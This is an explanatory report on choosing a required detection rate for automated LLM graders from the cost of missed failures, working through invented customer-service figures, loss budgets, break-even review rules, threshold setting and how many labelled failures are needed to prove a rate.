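# How high a detection rate an automated grader needs, given the cost of a missed failure

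## What an automated grader can miss, and the two ways its verdicts are used

An automated grader is a program that reads an AI system's output and marks it as passing or failing. Some graders are a few lines of ordinary code, which is enough to check that a reply contains an order number. If the check takes judgment, such as whether the assistant applied the refund policy correctly or gave safe medical advice, the grader is usually a large language model working from written instructions. Researchers often call this an "LLM judge". Developers use graders because people read slowly and cost money. But graders make mistakes, and when one passes a bad output, the mistake is easy to overlook because usually nobody looks at that output again. How many of these misses a team can accept depends on how much harm each one does and how the team uses the grader's verdicts.

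In this example, whose figures are all invented, a company's customer-service assistant holds 100,000 conversations a month and fails in 0.5% of them, or 500. A failure is any conversation that a competent human, applying the company's agreed definition, would mark as failing. Having a person judge a conversation costs $4, so judging all of them would cost $400,000 a month. The company therefore uses an automated grader, which wrongly flags 2% of the good conversations.

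### Four outcomes and four rates

A conversation is either a failure or good, and the grader either flags it or passes it, so a verdict can turn out in four ways. Suppose for now that the grader catches 80% of the failures. One month then looks like this:

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 400 (caught) | 100 (missed) | 500 |
| Good conversation | 1,990 (false alarms) | 97,510 | 99,500 |
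| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The detection rate is the share of real failures that the grader flags: 400 of 500, or 80%. Other names for it are true-positive rate (TPR), recall and sensitivity. The miss rate is what remains, here 20%.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of good outputs that the grader wrongly flags: 1,990 of 99,500, or 2%.
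- The failure rate, or prevalence, is the share of all outputs that are failures: 500 of 100,000, or 0.5%.
- The failure rate among passed outputs, also called the false omission rate, is the share of passed outputs that are in fact failures: 100 of 97,610, or about 0.1%.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so neither changes just because failures become more common, but the failure rate among passed outputs does. If the assistant got worse and failed in 5% of conversations, the same grader would miss 1,000 failures a month, and about 1.1% of the outputs it passed would be bad. A low failure rate among passed outputs may therefore be due more to a good assistant than to a good grader. At the current failure rate, even a grader that passed everything would have only 0.5% failures among its passed outputs.

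### Why agreement with humans misleads

Measuring how often a grader's verdict matches a human's can rank a useless grader above a useful one. The grader in the table matches the human verdict on 400 plus 97,510 conversations, which is 97.9% of the total. A grader that passes everything catches no failures, but it matches the human verdict on all 99,500 good conversations, so it agrees with humans 99.5% of the time. The useful grader scores lower because its 1,990 false alarms outnumber its 400 catches.

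The same thing happens with graders that people might actually choose between. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two graders tested on 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of them violations. The first grader caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second has higher overall agreement, about 90% compared with 85%, even though it misses 16 more violations, because it raises 64 fewer false alarms and all errors count equally towards agreement. Anyone who considers a missed violation worse than four false alarms should prefer the first grader.

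Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, recommend a different score, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of good outputs that the grader correctly passes. It works better than plain agreement for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. In their simulations, it picked the best of three graders 75% of the time, against 68% for plain agreement. But both scores weight misses against false alarms without considering what a miss costs the company. With 500 failures and 99,500 good conversations, one miss lowers balanced accuracy by as much as 199 false alarms do, while one miss lowers plain agreement by as much as one false alarm does.

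Much of the published research on graders nonetheless concerns agreement with humans. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders checking AI agents that handle live transactions, criticizes this research for showing whether a grader ranks outputs as a human would but not which failures it misses.

### Which class counts as "positive"

The meaning of true-positive rate (TPR) depends on the positive class, the outcome the test looks for, and writers on graders disagree about which outcome that is. If it is a failure, TPR is the share of failures the grader catches. If it is a pass, TPR is the share of good outputs the grader passes, and the share of failures caught is called the true-negative rate (TNR).

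A grader's TPR is its detection rate only if failures are the positive class. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models, none newer than 2025, grade automated feedback on students' faulty programs. They counted valid feedback as positive, so the detection rate is the TNR, which was typically below 25%. Most of the models had a TPR above 96%, and a reader who takes failures as the positive class would conclude that they caught nearly everything. Overall agreement was high even though the models missed most of the invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

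Like the rates, the names of the errors switch between papers, so a bad output that the grader passes may be called a "false positive" in one paper and a "false negative" in another. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as graders, uses "false positive" for a wrong solution that the grader accepted, and these made up 60–65% of the errors of the three best graders. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, uses "false negative" for a violation that the grader missed. For one model, Fanar, these outnumbered wrongly flagged responses by about fourteen to one in one setting.

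Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a popular course on testing AI products, have used both conventions. In *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (2025), they define TPR over the outputs that should pass, but a few lines later they call an undetected harmful suggestion a "false negative", which fits the opposite definition. In their more recent collection of questions and answers, *AI Evals*, "positive" means that an error is present.

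In this report, a failure is the positive class, and "detection rate" means the share of real failures that the grader flags. A true positive rate (TPR) quoted elsewhere measures the same thing only if its denominator is the number of failures rather than the number of good outputs.

### A release gate, and sampling with human review

A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version of a system when its test results are bad enough. The team runs the new version on a fixed set of test cases, the grader flags the outputs it judges to be failures, and a script compares the number of flags with a limit. If the number is under the limit, the version goes out without anyone having to read the outputs. Husain and Shankar write in *AI Evals* that such test sets are small, often 100 or so examples covering core features, past bugs and known edge cases. Because teams run these tests so often, the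 two advise using ordinary code rather than language-model graders where code can do the job.

One decision at the gate covers every later user. That decision depends on the total number of flags, so a single missed failure in the test set barely matters. The larger risk is that the grader misses a whole type of failure. Suppose the new version of the customer-service assistant quotes an expired refund policy, which raises its failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, and the grader's instructions contain the same expired policy. The number of flags does not rise, so the company releases the version and has 500 additional failures every month until someone finds the problem another way.

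Misses that fall evenly across all types of failure do less damage, but they shrink the change the gate is meant to detect. Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference in failure rate is the true difference multiplied by a factor, which is the grader's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. That factor is 0.78 for the grader in the table, so a true rise of 0.5 percentage points appears as a rise of 0.39.

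Sampling with human review covers conversations that have already happened. The grader checks all or some of the live conversations, and people read the ones it flags, plus a random sample of the ones it passes (a random audit). In the example, reading the 2,390 flagged conversations costs $9,560 a month, and about five in six of them turn out to be fine. Auditing 1,000 passed conversations costs another $4,000 and finds about one failure on average.

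That would be a poor return if the only aim were to catch individual failures. But people can't learn what the grader misses by reading only the conversations it flags, however carefully they read. Husain and Shankar make a related point in *AI Evals*. Choosing conversations with a classifier favours the problems it can already find, so they advise including some random ones in every batch. Failures that reviewers confirm can then go into the gate's test set, which often connects the two uses.

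A miss under this arrangement usually leads to less harm than a miss at the gate. One customer's problem goes uncorrected, but the audit may still include the next conversation with the same fault. Catching a failure also helps somewhat less than it might seem, because the customer has already read the bad answer, though the company can still apologise, give a refund and repair the assistant. Stopping a bad answer from reaching the customer requires a guardrail, a check that runs on each reply before it is sent. Husain and Shankar would almost never use a slow language-model grader for that.

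### How practitioners choose a target

The usual advice is to base the required detection rate on the consequences of errors. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar tell teams to measure both the detection rate and the share of good outputs that pass, and to choose acceptable levels for both based on the consequences in their own application. They advise putting the detection rate first when a missed failure would be serious. They add that when failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of needless review, as the 1,990 false alarms in the example show. In their earlier article for product managers, they say that a missed harmful suggestion is far worse than a false alarm in medical advice, but that a false alarm may be worse for a creative-writing assistant because it stifles good work.

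*Build an expert judge*, from Google's Chrome for Developers site, similarly has teams ask which mistake is worse and set their scores accordingly. It advises catching 100% of toxic slogans and accepting more false alarms, but balancing the two errors when judging whether a slogan suits the brand. *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, from Arize, which sells evaluation software, recommends writing down which error is worse before choosing any metric.

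This guidance is sensible, but it only indicates which way to lean and gives no formula for turning the cost of a missed failure into a required detection rate. The target of 100% shows the gap best, because a grader can reach it by flagging every conversation. The customer-service company would then be back to paying 400,000 dollars a month to read them all.

Several tool makers publish a fixed number instead:

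| Tool | Published target | What the target applies to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Eval | 0.90 | Detection rate and share of good outputs passed, each |
| Langfuse | 0.90 | The same two rates |
| Arize AX | 75–85% | Overall agreement with human labels |

AI Eval is an evaluation module for Drupal, a system for running websites. According to AI Eval's *Trusting your judges*, the 0.90 bar is a constant that individual sites cannot change. By default the bar is only advisory, and the module marks verdicts from a grader below it as "provisional". But a site can choose to record a pass that relies on such a grader as a fail, which makes the bar part of a release gate.

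Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring language-model applications, gives a worked example of a grader that looks for customers who asked for a human. The grader caught 13 of 14 cases, or 92.9%, and the recommendation was to ship it. One more miss would have lowered the rate to 86%, and the grader would have failed. The recommendation came with a warning to fix a conflict in the grader's instructions before relying on it for any decision that depends on catching every case.

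The Arize figure differs from the others because it is a target for agreement. In Arize's *Align evals to human feedback*, the company's automated assistant revises a grader until agreement reaches the "ideal" range and then stops. On an unfiltered sample of conversations, the grader that passes everything would already be above that range. The target is also hard to reconcile with the company's own guide, which warns against universal thresholds for agreement.

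Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, released a set of instructions for AI coding assistants. One of these, *Validate Evaluator*, also has fixed thresholds, with a target of more than 90% for both rates and a minimum of more than 80%.

A fixed bar fits the customer-service company badly, although it is easy to enforce and better than no test. A detection rate of 90% leaves 50 missed failures a month. The matching bar for good conversations allows a false-alarm rate of 10%, or 9,950 false alarms a month, which cost 39,800 dollars to read. If each failure does 5 dollars of harm and catching it prevents all of that harm, the company spends that money to avoid 2,250 dollars of damage. If each failure does 5,000 dollars of harm, the 50 misses alone cost 250,000 dollars a month, even though the grader meets the target.

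## Calculating the required detection rate from costs

To set a suitable detection target, a company has to start with the cost of one missed failure. The calculation is short, but for the same cost per miss, the result can vary widely depending on the company's goal. The company might want to cap its monthly losses, decide whether people should also read the conversations the grader passed, or find the best sensitivity setting for a grader it already has.

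The calculations assume that each miss does separate harm, so ten misses do ten times as much harm as one. This is reasonable when each miss means a customer gets a wrong answer about a refund, but not for a release decision, where one wrong verdict can lead to months of failures.

### What counts as the cost of a miss

The cost of a miss, C, is the harm that catching the failure would have prevented. Suppose an uncaught wrong answer costs the company $130 on average in complaints and lost business, while a caught one still costs $30 for an apology and a refund. C is the difference, $100.

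It is easy to assign the wrong costs by measuring different outcomes from different baselines. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found this mistake in the cost table of a widely used dataset on German bank loans. The table charges the bank 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. But a refused loan leaves the bank with the same cash either way, so the two entries should be equal. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome against one fixed baseline. He also notes that costs can be non-monetary, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness.

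Catching a failure may also help only some of the time. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (Hawkins, 2021) gives the example of a business trying to keep customers who are about to leave. If one attempt in five succeeds and a success is worth $1,000, spotting such a customer is worth $200. Likewise, if the company reaches only half the affected customers in time to put things right, C is half the harm that a timely correction would prevent.

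### A loss budget

Suppose the company can accept losing $5,000 a month to failures that its grader misses. Call this budget B. With N conversations, a failure rate p and a detection rate d, the grader misses N × p × (1 − d) failures a month, and each one costs C. Keeping the total within B requires

d ≥ 1 − B / (N × p × C)

B / C is the number of misses the company can afford, and N × p is the number of failures, here 500. If a miss costs $100, the company can afford 50 misses, so the grader must catch 90% of the failures. If a miss costs $1,000, the company can afford only 5, so the grader must catch 99%. If a miss costs $10, the company can afford to miss all 500 and needs no grader to stay within budget.

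The required detection rate also depends on how often the assistant fails. If the assistant got worse and failed in 1% of conversations, there would be 1,000 failures. The company could still afford only 50 misses at $100 each, so the grader would have to catch 95% of the failures. At $1,000 a miss, cutting failures from 500 to 50 lowers the required rate from 99% to 90%, and fixing the assistant may well be easier than finding a grader that misses only one failure in a hundred.

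All of these figures are averages. A grader that misses 50 failures in an average month will miss more than 50 in nearly half of all months. If misses occur independently, the average must be no more than about 40 to keep misses within 50 in 95% of months, which requires a detection rate of 0.92. To keep them within 5, the average must be no more than about 2.6, which requires a rate of 0.995. A test on labelled failures only estimates the grader's true detection rate, so the grader has to score somewhat above the required rate in testing.

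### Break-even with full human review

The $5,000 budget is simply a limit that the company chose. It could instead compare the harm from misses with the price of preventing it, which it can do by having people read the passed conversations as well. Let c be the cost of review, $4 per conversation, and q the failure rate among passed outputs. Reading one passed conversation saves q × C on average, assuming that the reader recognises every failure, so full review pays when

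q × C > c

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the grader passes 97,510 good conversations a month. Reading those costs $390,040 and finds nothing. Each missed failure among them saves C, less the $4 spent on reading it. At C = $1,000 that is $996, so there have to be at least 392 missed failures to cover the cost, and the grader leaves that many only if it catches fewer than about 22% of the 500. In symbols, with f for the false-alarm rate, the company should leave the passed conversations unread as long as

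d ≥ 1 − c(1 − p)(1 − f) / (p(C − c))

The table sets these minimum rates beside those from the loss budget.

| Cost of a miss | Affordable misses a month | Minimum rate, $5,000 budget | Minimum rate, break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 500 | 0 | None: full review never pays |
| $100 | 50 | 0.90 | None: full review never pays |
| $1,000 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| $10,000 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| $100,000 | 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

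If a missed failure costs less than about $784, reviewing every conversation the grader passes costs more than it saves, whatever the detection rate. Even if the grader caught nothing, failures would be too rare among those conversations to justify the cost of reading them all.

Quality engineers know this comparison as the all-or-none rule, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming set out in *Out of the Crisis*. It concerns a factory that buys parts, some of them defective. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the factory should divide the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below.

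In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit would break even if 1% were defective. Only 0.015% were defective, yet the firm tested them all, which wasted nearly $18 on every set of 60 circuits. In another, a department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. Its break-even point was 0.05%, and since 0.1% of transactions contained mistakes, the store was right to check them all.

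The rule is to read either all of the passed conversations or none, because reading half of them costs half as much and saves half as much. If reading half is worthwhile, reading all of them is better. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* found that, under certain conditions, the cheapest plan for a series of inspection stages also inspects either the whole batch or nothing at each stage.

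Deming's rule still requires random audits of passed conversations, because it works only if someone tracks the failure rate. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the defect rate is stable. An AI assistant whose failure rate jumps after an update breaks that assumption of stability. Papadakis, who examined several manufacturing cases in 1985, also calls continuous monitoring a critical assumption. The manufacturers in those cases followed the rule and aimed to improve each process until they could stop full inspection, but in several cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

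A grader makes the rule more useful by sorting conversations into two groups with very different failure rates. Without a grader, the company should read every conversation if a miss costs more than $800, and none otherwise. With the 80% grader, about one in six flagged conversations is a failure, so reading them pays once a miss costs more than about $24. Reading the passed conversations pays only if a miss costs more than about $3,900. If the cost is between $24 and $3,900, the cheapest policy is to read only the flagged conversations.

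This leaves out the cost of building and running the grader. Hawkins includes it by requiring the value of the catches, minus the cost of the false alarms, to reach a minimum return. At C = $100, reading the 1,990 false alarms costs $7,960 and each catch is worth $96, so the grader needs 83 catches a month, a detection rate of 0.17, to cover the cost of reading them. If the grader cost $10,000 a month to run, it would need 188 catches, a detection rate of 0.38, to cover both costs.

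### Why the two minimum rates disagree

At $1,000 a miss, the minimum detection rate is 0.99 under the loss budget and 0.22 under the break-even rule. Both are correct. A grader that catches 22% of failures lets through about $390,000 of harm a month, 78 times the budget, but having people read the passed conversations would cost just as much. The loss budget gives the same rate as the break-even rule if B is set to the cost of full review, about $390,000.

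The 80% grader falls between them. Its 100 misses cost $100,000 a month, twenty times the budget, and removing them by full review would cost about $390,000, or roughly $3,900 per failure found. A company might pay this because it believes a miss costs more than $1,000, in which case it should use the higher figure in the formula, or because it has another reason for the limit, such as a contract or a regulator. If neither is true, it should look for a better grader or a more reliable assistant, or accept a larger loss. A grader that passes the break-even test can still leave unacceptable losses, because passing means only that full human review would cost more than it saves.

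If reviewers also miss failures, the two minimum rates move in opposite directions. If they recognise only 80% of the failures they read, reviewing a failure the grader missed saves the company an average of $800 instead of $1,000. Full review is then worth its cost only if the grader catches less than about 2% of failures. If reviewers recognise fewer than 78%, full review is never worth its cost at $1,000 per miss. At $10,000 per miss, the break-even detection rate falls only from 92% to 90%.

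The budget is harder to meet because a flagged failure helps only if the reviewer agrees that it is one. The combined detection rate is therefore the grader's rate multiplied by the reviewers' rate. If reviewers recognise 95% of the failures they see, the grader needs a rate of about 0.95 to reach a combined 0.90. A combined 0.99 is impossible, since reviewers would still miss 25 failures a month if the grader flagged every conversation.

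*The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* modelled this problem for factories. Under some conditions, the best number and placement of inspection stations depended on the general level of inspectors' errors, while variation in their performance mattered little. So the company should at least know its reviewers' average miss rate. That rate is probably higher on conversations the grader passed than on those it flagged, because failures the grader missed are likely to be subtler.

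### Setting the grader's threshold

Many graders return a score and flag any output that scores above a cut-off chosen by the team. Lowering the cut-off catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives an ROC curve, which usually climbs steeply and then flattens.

The cheapest point on the curve depends on what each kind of error costs. One more percentage point of false alarms means 995 more good conversations to read, at a cost of $3,980. One more percentage point of detection means 5 more failures caught, which at C = $100 saves $480 after the cost of reading them. The company should therefore keep lowering the cut-off as long as each extra point of false alarms brings at least 8.3 extra points of detection. On a smooth curve, the cheapest cut-off is where the slope equals

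((1 − p) / p) × (c / (C − c))

At C = $1,000 this slope is only 0.8, so the company should accept many more false alarms.

The same rule works for single conversations. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) summarises Elkan's result that an item should be flagged when its probability of being a failure is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Here a false alarm costs $4 and a miss costs $96 more than a catch, so the threshold is 4 / (4 + 96), or 4%. This equals Deming's ratio, c / C.

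A 4% threshold works only if the grader's probabilities are accurate. *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a study of routing outputs by a grader's confidence, notes that language models are often overconfident about wrong answers (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026). Ling and Sheng describe a method that doesn't need accurate probabilities. It tries different thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest cost, so the grader only has to rank outputs correctly.

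Suppose the company's grader has three possible cut-offs, again with invented figures. The middle one is the 80% grader from before.

| Cut-off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost of reading flags | Total cost if a miss costs $100 | Total cost if a miss costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.5% | $3,190 | $23,190 | $203,190 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 2% | $9,560 | $19,560 | $109,560 |
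| Low | 0.90 | 6% | $25,680 | $30,680 | $75,680 |

At $100 per missed failure, the middle cut-off has the lowest total cost, but its misses cost $10,000, twice the budget. The low cut-off meets the budget but costs $11,120 more overall. At $1,000 per miss, the low cut-off has the lowest total cost, but its misses cost $50,000, ten times the budget. Even a useless grader has a cheapest setting, which may be to flag nothing. Finding the cheapest setting therefore makes the best use of a grader but doesn't show that the grader is good enough.

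Elkan observed that multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the best decision unchanged. Hawkins adds that it does change the minimum acceptable performance. If a miss cost $1,000 instead of $100 and a review cost $40 instead of $4, the cheapest cut-off would stay the same. But with the budget still at $5,000, the required detection rate would rise from 0.90 to 0.99.

A team that ignores these costs and picks the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy is still assuming a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows this for Youden's index, a medical score that ranks cut-offs exactly as balanced accuracy does. The implied ratio depends on how common the condition is. Here, balanced accuracy counts one miss as 199 false alarms, which is right for the company only if a miss costs $800. If a miss costs $100, choosing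 by balanced accuracy would give the company the low cut-off, which is the most expensive of the three.

### When nobody can price a miss

All of this requires a figure for C, which many teams would say they don't have. The objection is older than AI graders. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, accepts the logic of Deming's ratio but points out that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

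A rough range for the cost of a miss is often enough. Of the three cut-offs, the middle one is cheapest when a miss costs between about $64 and $322, so a company that is sure the cost is between $80 and $300 doesn't need a more precise estimate. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* builds on this idea with a method for comparing classifiers when users can't specify error costs or failure rates precisely.

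Medical researchers use a related technique called decision curve analysis. They ask how many patients a doctor would send for a biopsy to find one cancer. The company can similarly ask how many conversations it would pay someone to read to find one failure. If the answer is 25, finding a failure is worth $100, and the company accepts 24 false alarms per catch. The test's net benefit is then the number of catches minus one twenty-fourth of the false alarms. The 80% grader makes 400 catches and raises 1,990 false alarms a month, for a net benefit of 317 catches. Repeating the calculation for a range of answers shows that this grader does better than reading every conversation or none when a miss costs between about $24 and $3,900.

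In some applications, the required detection rate barely changes once a miss costs several times as much as a false alarm. *Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit of autism screening models, calculated the threshold with the lowest total cost for one model at several ratios of miss cost to false-alarm cost. At that threshold, the model caught 50% of cases when the two costs were equal, 73% at two to one, and 99.8% at five to one. Higher ratios changed almost nothing. But about four in ten of the people flagged at the higher ratios were real cases. When failures are as rare as the company's, the ratio has to be far higher before the detection rate levels off.

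A cost range is less useful with the loss budget. If a miss costs between $50 and $500, the required detection rate is between 0.80 and 0.98, and a cautious company would have to use 0.98.

Another option is to set a minimum detection rate and then reduce false alarms as far as it allows. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes doing this with a language model that filters alerts about passwords and keys left in code. Hiding an alert about a real credential can do more harm than showing a developer an unnecessary one, so the team advanced a new version only if any drop in the detection rate stayed within a range set beforehand. Among the versions that qualified, they chose the one that removed the most false alarms. On their offline test data, false alarms fell by 95% while detection stayed within the limit.

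GitHub doesn't publish the limit, and choosing one is the hard part. In the company's case, a floor of 0.95 would mean accepting 25 missed failures a month, so choosing it means deciding that 25 is tolerable, even without estimating their cost. If the assistant got worse and its failure rate rose to 5%, the same floor would let through 250 failures a month. It is safer to set the maximum number of misses first and recalculate the required detection rate whenever the failure rate changes.

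A single minimum detection rate also treats all failures alike. Suppose that 480 of the 500 failures are routine and cost $50 each, while 20 are severe and cost $1,300 each. The average cost is still $100, so the budget formula gives 0.90 as before. But a grader could reach 0.90 while missing all 20 severe failures and 30 routine ones, and the company would lose $27,500. Setting a separate minimum for each tier of severity prevents this. If the grader misses at most one severe failure a month, the company can afford 74 routine misses, so the minimum rates are 0.95 for severe failures and about 0.85 for routine ones. The grader may then miss more failures in total, but the losses stay within $5,000. Setting tiers also requires only a ranking of harms and a limit on misses for each, which people may find easier to agree on than a price.

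Car makers use ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which classifies hazards by how badly they could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can avoid harm. The standard sets targets for the share of hardware faults that a design must detect or make harmless, with higher targets for more serious hazard classes. Engineers can apply these targets without putting a price on an injury.

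The precedent supports setting stricter targets for worse failures, but not using the standard's percentages for a grader. Those percentages apply to random hardware faults, such as a component wearing out. Engineers can list the ways a component fails and estimate how often each occurs, and a second component will often keep working when the first breaks. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an assistant can fail. A grader's misses also tend to be systematic, as with the expired refund policy, and running the grader a second time won't catch those. ISO 26262 handles systematic faults, including software bugs, mainly through requirements on how engineers develop and test the system rather than through coverage percentages.

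## How many labelled failures are needed to prove the rate

To check whether its grader reaches the required detection rate, the company tests it on labelled failures, which are conversations that people have confirmed as failures. In a test with few failures, a mediocre grader may catch them all by luck, or a good one may miss some. The higher the required rate, the more labelled failures the company needs to rule out luck.

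### Only the failures count

Only labelled failures help to measure the detection rate. If reviewers label 1,000 random conversations and the failure rate is 0.5%, about 5 of them will be failures. A grader that catches all 5 could still have a true detection rate of only 55%, because a grader with that rate would catch all 5 about one time in twenty. The other 995 labels help to measure the false-alarm rate.

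A large set of labels can still contain too few failures to prove a high detection rate. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) tested a language model that screens research literature. The researchers used a standard survey formula to choose a sample of 368 sources, and the model agreed with them on 96%. But the model voted "yes" on only 11 sources. If the sample contained 11 relevant sources and the model found them all, that would prove only that its detection rate is at least 76%.

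In *MemoReason* (2026), a person marked 200 answers as matching or not matching a reference answer, and the grader agreed every time. The paper reports a lower bound of 98.2% for both the share of matches the grader recognises and the share of non-matches it recognises. That bound requires 200 examples of each kind, but there were only 200 in total. With 100 of each, the same method would give 96.4%. If only 20 were non-matches, the bound for those would be 83%.

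### The zero-miss rule

If a grader's true detection rate is t, it catches one randomly chosen failure with probability t, two in a row with probability t × t, and n in a row with probability tⁿ. The company can therefore choose n so that

tⁿ ≤ 0.05

A grader with a true rate of t or lower then catches all n failures at most 5% of the time. If the company's grader catches them all, the company can claim a rate above t with 95% confidence. The test "proves" the rate only in this sense, since a grader with a true rate of t or lower still has up to a 5% chance of passing.

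If the company allows a miss or two, it needs a longer test for the same confidence:

| Rate to prove | Failures needed, no misses | Failures needed, one miss | Failures needed, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

For any other result, the company can calculate the exact lower bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound. If the grader caught x of n failures, the bound is the detection rate at which a grader would have exactly a 5% chance of catching x or more. At any lower rate, the chance would be smaller. A spreadsheet can calculate the bound as the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1. When x equals n, the bound is the same as the one from the zero-miss rule.

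*RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on improving the written criteria that graders follow, uses the same formula to decide whether to accept a change. A change must have a high enough lower bound on the share of cases it repairs and a low enough upper bound on the share it makes worse.

The Wald interval, the more familiar textbook method, fails here because for 29 catches out of 29 it gives a detection rate of 100% with no margin of error. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead, because the Wald interval is unreliable when a dataset contains few errors (as few as 80 in one of its comparisons). Uncertainty about the detection rate also carries over into any release test that corrects for the grader's mistakes, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows.

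All these bounds assume that the labelled failures are drawn independently from the failures the grader will face. Sampling live conversations at random satisfies this assumption. Thirty failures caused by the same outage may provide little more evidence than one.

### How the cost of a miss sets the number of labels

For high detection rates, the zero-miss rule is close to a much simpler one:

n ≈ 3 / (1 − t)

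Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a medical article from 1983 on the same problem, Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Under the loss budget, the miss rate 1 − t may be at most B / (N × p × C), so

n ≈ 3 × N × p × C / B

If a miss costs ten times as much and everything else stays fixed, you need about ten times as many labelled failures. The table shows this for the $5,000 monthly budget, along with the cost of finding the failures by reading random conversations at $4 each.

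| Cost of a miss | Required rate | Labelled failures, no misses | Conversations to read | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.90 | 29 | 5,800 | $23,200 |
| $1,000 | 0.99 | 299 | 59,800 | $239,200 |
| $10,000 | 0.999 | 2,995 | 599,000 | $2,396,000 |

The numbers of conversations to read are averages, so to be 95% sure of finding at least 29 failures, the company should plan to read about 7,700. In the last row, the assistant produces only 500 failures a month, so reviewers would have to read every conversation for six months, and the company would be paying for the full human review that the grader was meant to replace.

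A more reliable assistant lowers the required detection rate, but proving that rate takes about as much reading. If the company cuts its failures from 500 to 50 a month and each miss costs $1,000, the test needs 29 labelled failures instead of 299. But failures are now ten times as rare, so finding 29 still means reading 58,000 conversations. The number of conversations to read is roughly 3 × N × C / B, which doesn't depend on the failure rate.

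The break-even rule is far easier to satisfy. If each miss costs $1,000, it requires a detection rate of only about 22%, and catching 2 out of 2 labelled failures is enough to prove that. So the same company might need 2 or 299, depending on which rule it applies.

### Whether 30 to 50 failures are enough

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. It suggests putting 10–20% of these in the grader's instructions, using 40–45% to refine the grader and keeping the remaining 40–45% for one final test. When possible, the final test should include 30 to 50 failures and the same number of good examples. Even the minimum of 30 each requires 60 test examples, and therefore about 135 labels in total, because the final test gets at most 45% of them.

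The exact bounds show how much such a test can prove:

| Result on labelled failures | Measured rate | Rate proved at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 90% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 76% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 64% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 94% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 80% |

Thirty labelled failures are enough to prove a detection rate of 90% only if the grader catches all of them. Teams that apply a 90% target to the measured rate will accept graders whose true rate could be well below 80%. In Langfuse's worked example, the grader caught 13 of 14 cases, which proves only that its true rate is at least 70%.

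The advice works better for its main purpose, helping a team build a usable grader. A grader with a true detection rate of 60% has almost no chance of catching 27 out of 30 failures, so a test of this size reliably identifies poor graders. But it can't distinguish a grader that catches 90% of failures from one that catches 97%. At $100 a miss, the first would cost $5,000 a month in missed failures and the second $1,500.

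### The aerospace standard

Engineers who look for cracks in spacecraft parts have used the 29-failure test for decades. According to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), NASA's standard requires that inspections of critical metal parts on crewed spacecraft detect 90% of flaws with 95% confidence. One approved way to show this uses at least 29 specimens, each with an artificial flaw of the size inspectors need to find. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains that an inspector who finds all 29 meets the requirement, by the same exact bound as above. Generazio's *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* traces NASA's acceptance of the method to statistical work published in 1976 and 1982.

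The standard is a precedent for demanding a lower bound instead of a good score, but a weaker one for the 90% figure. The test covers flaws of one size, and engineers must separately show that inspectors find larger flaws at least as easily. An AI assistant's failures have no equivalent of size that shows which are easier to find. A grader that catches subtle errors in refund calculations may miss an obvious privacy breach because its instructions never mention privacy.

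Two of NASA's other rules would also suit automated graders. The standard requires measuring the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate. An early version also ties each qualification to one inspector and one written procedure, and the qualification expires after three years. By the same logic, a grader with a new model or new instructions would have to qualify again.

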